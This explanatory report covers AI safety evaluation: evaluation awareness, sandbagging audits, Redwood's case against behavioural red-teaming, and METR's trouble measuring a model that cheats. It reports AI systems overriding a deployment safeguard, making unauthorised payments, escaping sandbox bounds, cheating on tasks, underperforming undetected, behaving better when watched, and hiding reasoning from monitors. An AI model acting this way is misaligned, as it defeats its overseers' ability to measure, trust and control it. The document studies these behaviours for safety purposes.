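But a developer who assumes hostility will treat every capable system alike, although the systems' conduct differs a lot. OpenAI put several systems in simulated workplaces, with email, browsers and sales software, and gave them deliberately ambiguous instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised payment, 18.8% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 3.4%. Astra is the more capable of the two, so a developer who went by capability alone would put the tighter restrictions on the better-behaved system. The measurements also show which precautions help. When OpenAI gave both systems a policy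 on when to ask the user for approval, Sol's rate fell to 8.0%, while Astra's fell only slightly, to 3.0%.

Most of the misconduct that OpenAI finds in coding work doesn't look hostile either. OpenAI attributes it to overeagerness combined with reading the user's instructions too permissively. In one case, a user asked Astra to deploy emergency changes that nobody had reviewed, and Astra rewrote the safeguard that blocked them. Clearer permissions might prevent that kind of misconduct, but they wouldn't stop a model that was trying to sabotage the work.

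A developer who assumes the system is hostile still needs to test how much harm it could do. A hostile system might deliberately do badly on those tests too.

### Systems that recognise tests

If an AI system behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, evaluations may underestimate how dangerous it is. An insurer would have a similar problem if it measured speeds only at speed cameras, where drivers slow down. The insurer could measure speeds elsewhere without telling anyone, but AI developers have more trouble designing a test that the system doesn't suspect is a test.

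Let r be the share of tests that a system recognises, a its rate of harmful acts when it thinks it is in a test, and b its rate when it thinks the situation is real. Testers observe

ra + (1 − r)b.

Suppose the system misbehaves 5% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 20% of tests, testers see misbehaviour in 4% of them. If the next version recognises 80% of tests, testers see misbehaviour in only 1%. The new version looks four times as safe, although its behaviour in real use may not have changed.

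In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 systems can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each system which was which. The systems scored between 76% and 89% on a measure equivalent to picking out the test when given one record of each kind, where guessing would score 50%. The newest system from each of the three closed developers did better than its predecessors. In *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Constantin (2026) reports that Neo Research also found the ability in two Chinese systems, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

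Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on what a system would notice without being prompted, provided it answers honestly. They also found that the scores depend on who wrote the real conversations. Every system they checked rated conversations written by one Claude model as the most like real use, and the mix of authors was enough to change the ranking of the systems.

An AI system's awareness that it is being tested can grow during training. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. Li and colleagues write that Anthropic reported a rise from 20% to 80% in how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was in a test.

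*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives newer figures from the system cards of late 2026. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks with Sol and Astra to see how each would have behaved. Apollo ran its own tests of Astra for three days. Anthropic looked for signs of evaluation awareness inside its systems and counted a case only if the awareness seemed to affect a choice the system made.

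| System and setting | Cases with awareness | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, replayed coding tasks | 2.8% | Stated in its reasoning |
| GPT-6 Astra, replayed coding tasks | 9.6% | Stated in its reasoning |
| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo's tests at maximum effort | 50.6% | Stated in its reasoning |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's audits | 36% | Internal signals linked to a choice |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's audits | 43% | Internal signals linked to a choice |

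The OpenAI and Anthropic figures measure different things, so we can't use them to rank the companies. The figures for stated awareness are probably too low, since Anthropic says its Mythos 5 system didn't always put its awareness into words. Apollo saw low rates of misbehaviour in Astra, but concluded that with so much awareness and so little time, these rates were not substantial evidence either way.

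### How much awareness changes behaviour

A system might recognise every test and behave the same anyway, in which case a and b would be equal and awareness wouldn't matter. cheema complains that Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 hardly estimates the size or direction of awareness's effect on behaviour.

To estimate how much a system changes its behaviour when it believes it is being tested, researchers can change that belief. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs with the line and 34% without it. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 53% with the line and 57% without it. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but the 27-point difference for Fable 5.2 is hard to attribute to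 chance.

Older systems can react strongly too. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which ten systems faced everyday dilemmas and a rule about how to choose. They followed the rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers. The increase was about 5 percentage points in one system and 50 in another, so a developer can't apply one system's correction factor to the next.

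Anthropic suppressed the internal signals in Claude Opus 4.6 that are associated with recognising a test. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful requests. The system may behave better when it recognises a test. Alternatively, checking for a test may be part of how it detects suspicious requests, so suppressing that check makes it worse at detecting them. In that case, the unaltered system may behave as well in real use as it does in tests.

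A system that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is, because it may do things in a simulation that it wouldn't do if they had consequences. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which it seemed to have internet access. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. It often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and AISI couldn't yet tell how much this affected its behavior.

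Developers can't take good behaviour for granted even in a system that would misbehave only when it thought nothing was at stake. In 2026, several systems under test left their intended bounds, some after wrongly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

### Hidden ability

Researchers say a system is sandbagging when it hides what it can do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators would notice. One team prepared five systems, training two to underperform on some tests and giving the other three odd but harmless habits. A second team had to work out which systems were sandbagging.

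After up to 160 hours of work, the second team had classified one of the five systems correctly. It had missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly labeled all three harmless systems as sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the systems, it caught the sandbagger it had missed, but it still got only two of the five right, compared with an average of 2.5 for random guessing.

However, training on a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore every sandbagger's full performance. It also improved some of the harmless systems, so the team couldn't tell the two kinds apart. This matters less for a dangerous-capability evaluation, where the developer needs to know how well the system can perform rather than whether its earlier low score was deliberate.

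Taylor and colleagues warn that their sandbaggers may have been unusually easy to restore, because the first team had trained them directly to underperform. A system that underperformed for reasons of its own might resist being restored. The tests also had clear right answers, which are much harder to demonstrate when the task is to design a new weapon, and all the systems came from one base model.

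OpenAI found that when it told Astra to underperform, Astra could do so without its monitors noticing. This shows that Astra is able to underperform undetected, but it is little evidence of whether Astra would do so unasked.

### Redwood's case against behavioural red-teaming

A developer worried that its system may be hostile can put it in many tempting situations and look for serious misbehaviour. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* accepts that this could expose a hostile system, particularly a careless one, but argues that the developer would learn much less from finding no misbehaviour.

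Redwood measures evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely a result is if the system is harmless than if it is hostile. If a developer starts with a 20% chance that the system is hostile, the odds are four to one that it is harmless. A clean test with a factor of 2 raises the odds to eight to one, which leaves an 11% chance of hostility. A factor of 20 raises them to eighty to one, which leaves about 1%. Redwood thinks a developer needs a factor of about 20 to rely on the test alone. It thinks red-teaming might provide a factor of 2, but that reaching 10 would be hard. A method that correctly identifies both harmless and hostile systems 90% of the time has a factor of only 9.

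The factor is low because a capable hostile system could look about as innocent as a harmless one. Harmless systems also make strange mistakes, so a suspicious result may mean nothing. If testers search harder, they can probably get any system to misbehave, hostile or not. And if the developer has trained the system on situations like those in the test, good behaviour in the test is even weaker evidence. Redwood adds that a developer that wants to release the system will have plenty of room to interpret ambiguous results in its own favour.

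A developer can run several tests, but their factors multiply only if the tests are independent. Four independent tests with a factor of 2 each have a combined factor of 16, which would bring the 20% down to about 1.5%. If a hostile system passes all four because it recognises them all, the four passes are no more evidence than one.

OpenAI's replayed coding tasks support a better reply. Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either system mentioned that it might be in a test, Astra received about 57% fewer. If Astra had been behaving well only for the testers, we would expect excluding those tasks to shrink the improvement. The tasks were also fairly realistic. When OpenAI showed another system an original task and Astra's replay of it and asked which was the original, it wrongly picked the replay 42.6% of the time,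 close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This is decent evidence that developers can measure ordinary misconduct, with one serious reservation. OpenAI identified misconduct by having a monitor read the systems' reasoning, and it found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. Some of the fall in measured misconduct may therefore come from Astra revealing less.

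The reply also doesn't address Redwood's main worry. The flags mostly concern overreach, and neither system received one at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for acts that form part of a broader harmful plan. But a system waiting for a better opportunity to carry out such a plan would also have received no flags at that level. So a developer can reasonably use these measurements to choose between Sol and Astra for office work, but not to show that Astra would be safe with access it has never had.

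### One system, three time horizons

Assumptions about how a system behaves can also change measurements of its capability. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the system completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on its software tasks (METR, 2026). Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

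METR then had to decide what to do with those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, though both come from the same system and the same attempts. To see how this can happen, suppose a system makes ten attempts at long tasks, solves two honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if we discard the attempts where it cheated and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so tasks of this length are beyond the system's horizon under the first two rules and well within it under the third.

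Each rule depends on an assumption about what Sol could have done otherwise. Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's usual practice, assumes that Sol couldn't have solved the task honestly, so it could underestimate a system that cheats because cheating is easier. Discarding the attempts assumes that Sol would have done about as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting cheating as success assumes that the same trick would work outside the test.

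The best rule depends on the threat model. Someone worried that a system will automate AI research should probably count cheating as failure, because real research has no hidden answer to extract. Someone worried that a system will break into computers has more reason to count some cheating as success, because finding and exploiting a bug is the skill in question. But neither can use the figures with much confidence. METR considers none of them a robust measurement and says that task wording can affect how often a system cheats.

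Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that, at 11.3 hours, Sol would be roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. METR instead based its conclusion on OpenAI's results on other benchmarks and the long-term trend. These suggested that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading systems, so METR didn't think Sol could fully automate AI research.

### When a clean record is worrying

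METR found Sol's open misconduct partly reassuring. OpenAI's monitoring had caught it, and OpenAI had told METR about it, which suggested that they would also have caught something worse. METR would be more worried by a later system with far fewer visible faults, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

METR's reasoning is sound. Suppose a developer thinks its next system has a 60% chance of being openly careless, a 30% chance of being well behaved and a 10% chance of being hostile and hiding it. Systems of the last two kinds would always have a clean record, and a careless one never would. A clean record therefore rules out carelessness, which raises the chance that the system is well behaved from 30% to 75% and the chance that it is hostile from 10% to 25%. This is good news overall, but it also gives the developer more reason than before to look for hidden hostility.

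Astra appeared ten weeks later with a much cleaner record. In one test, where a warning or an access restriction blocked the task, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built that test after it had finished training Astra, so Astra can't have learned the right answers to it. But Astra also mentioned tests more often than Sol and revealed less in its reasoning. This behavior would fit METR's description of a worrying system as well as OpenAI's description of a better one.

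METR doesn't think that ordinary tests before release can settle the question, because outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. A clean record of the system's reasoning is also weaker evidence if the developer penalised the system during training for what it wrote there, because the system may have learned to stop writing it down. OpenAI told METR that it had avoided doing this with Sol, and said it was "fairly confident" that there had been no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra.
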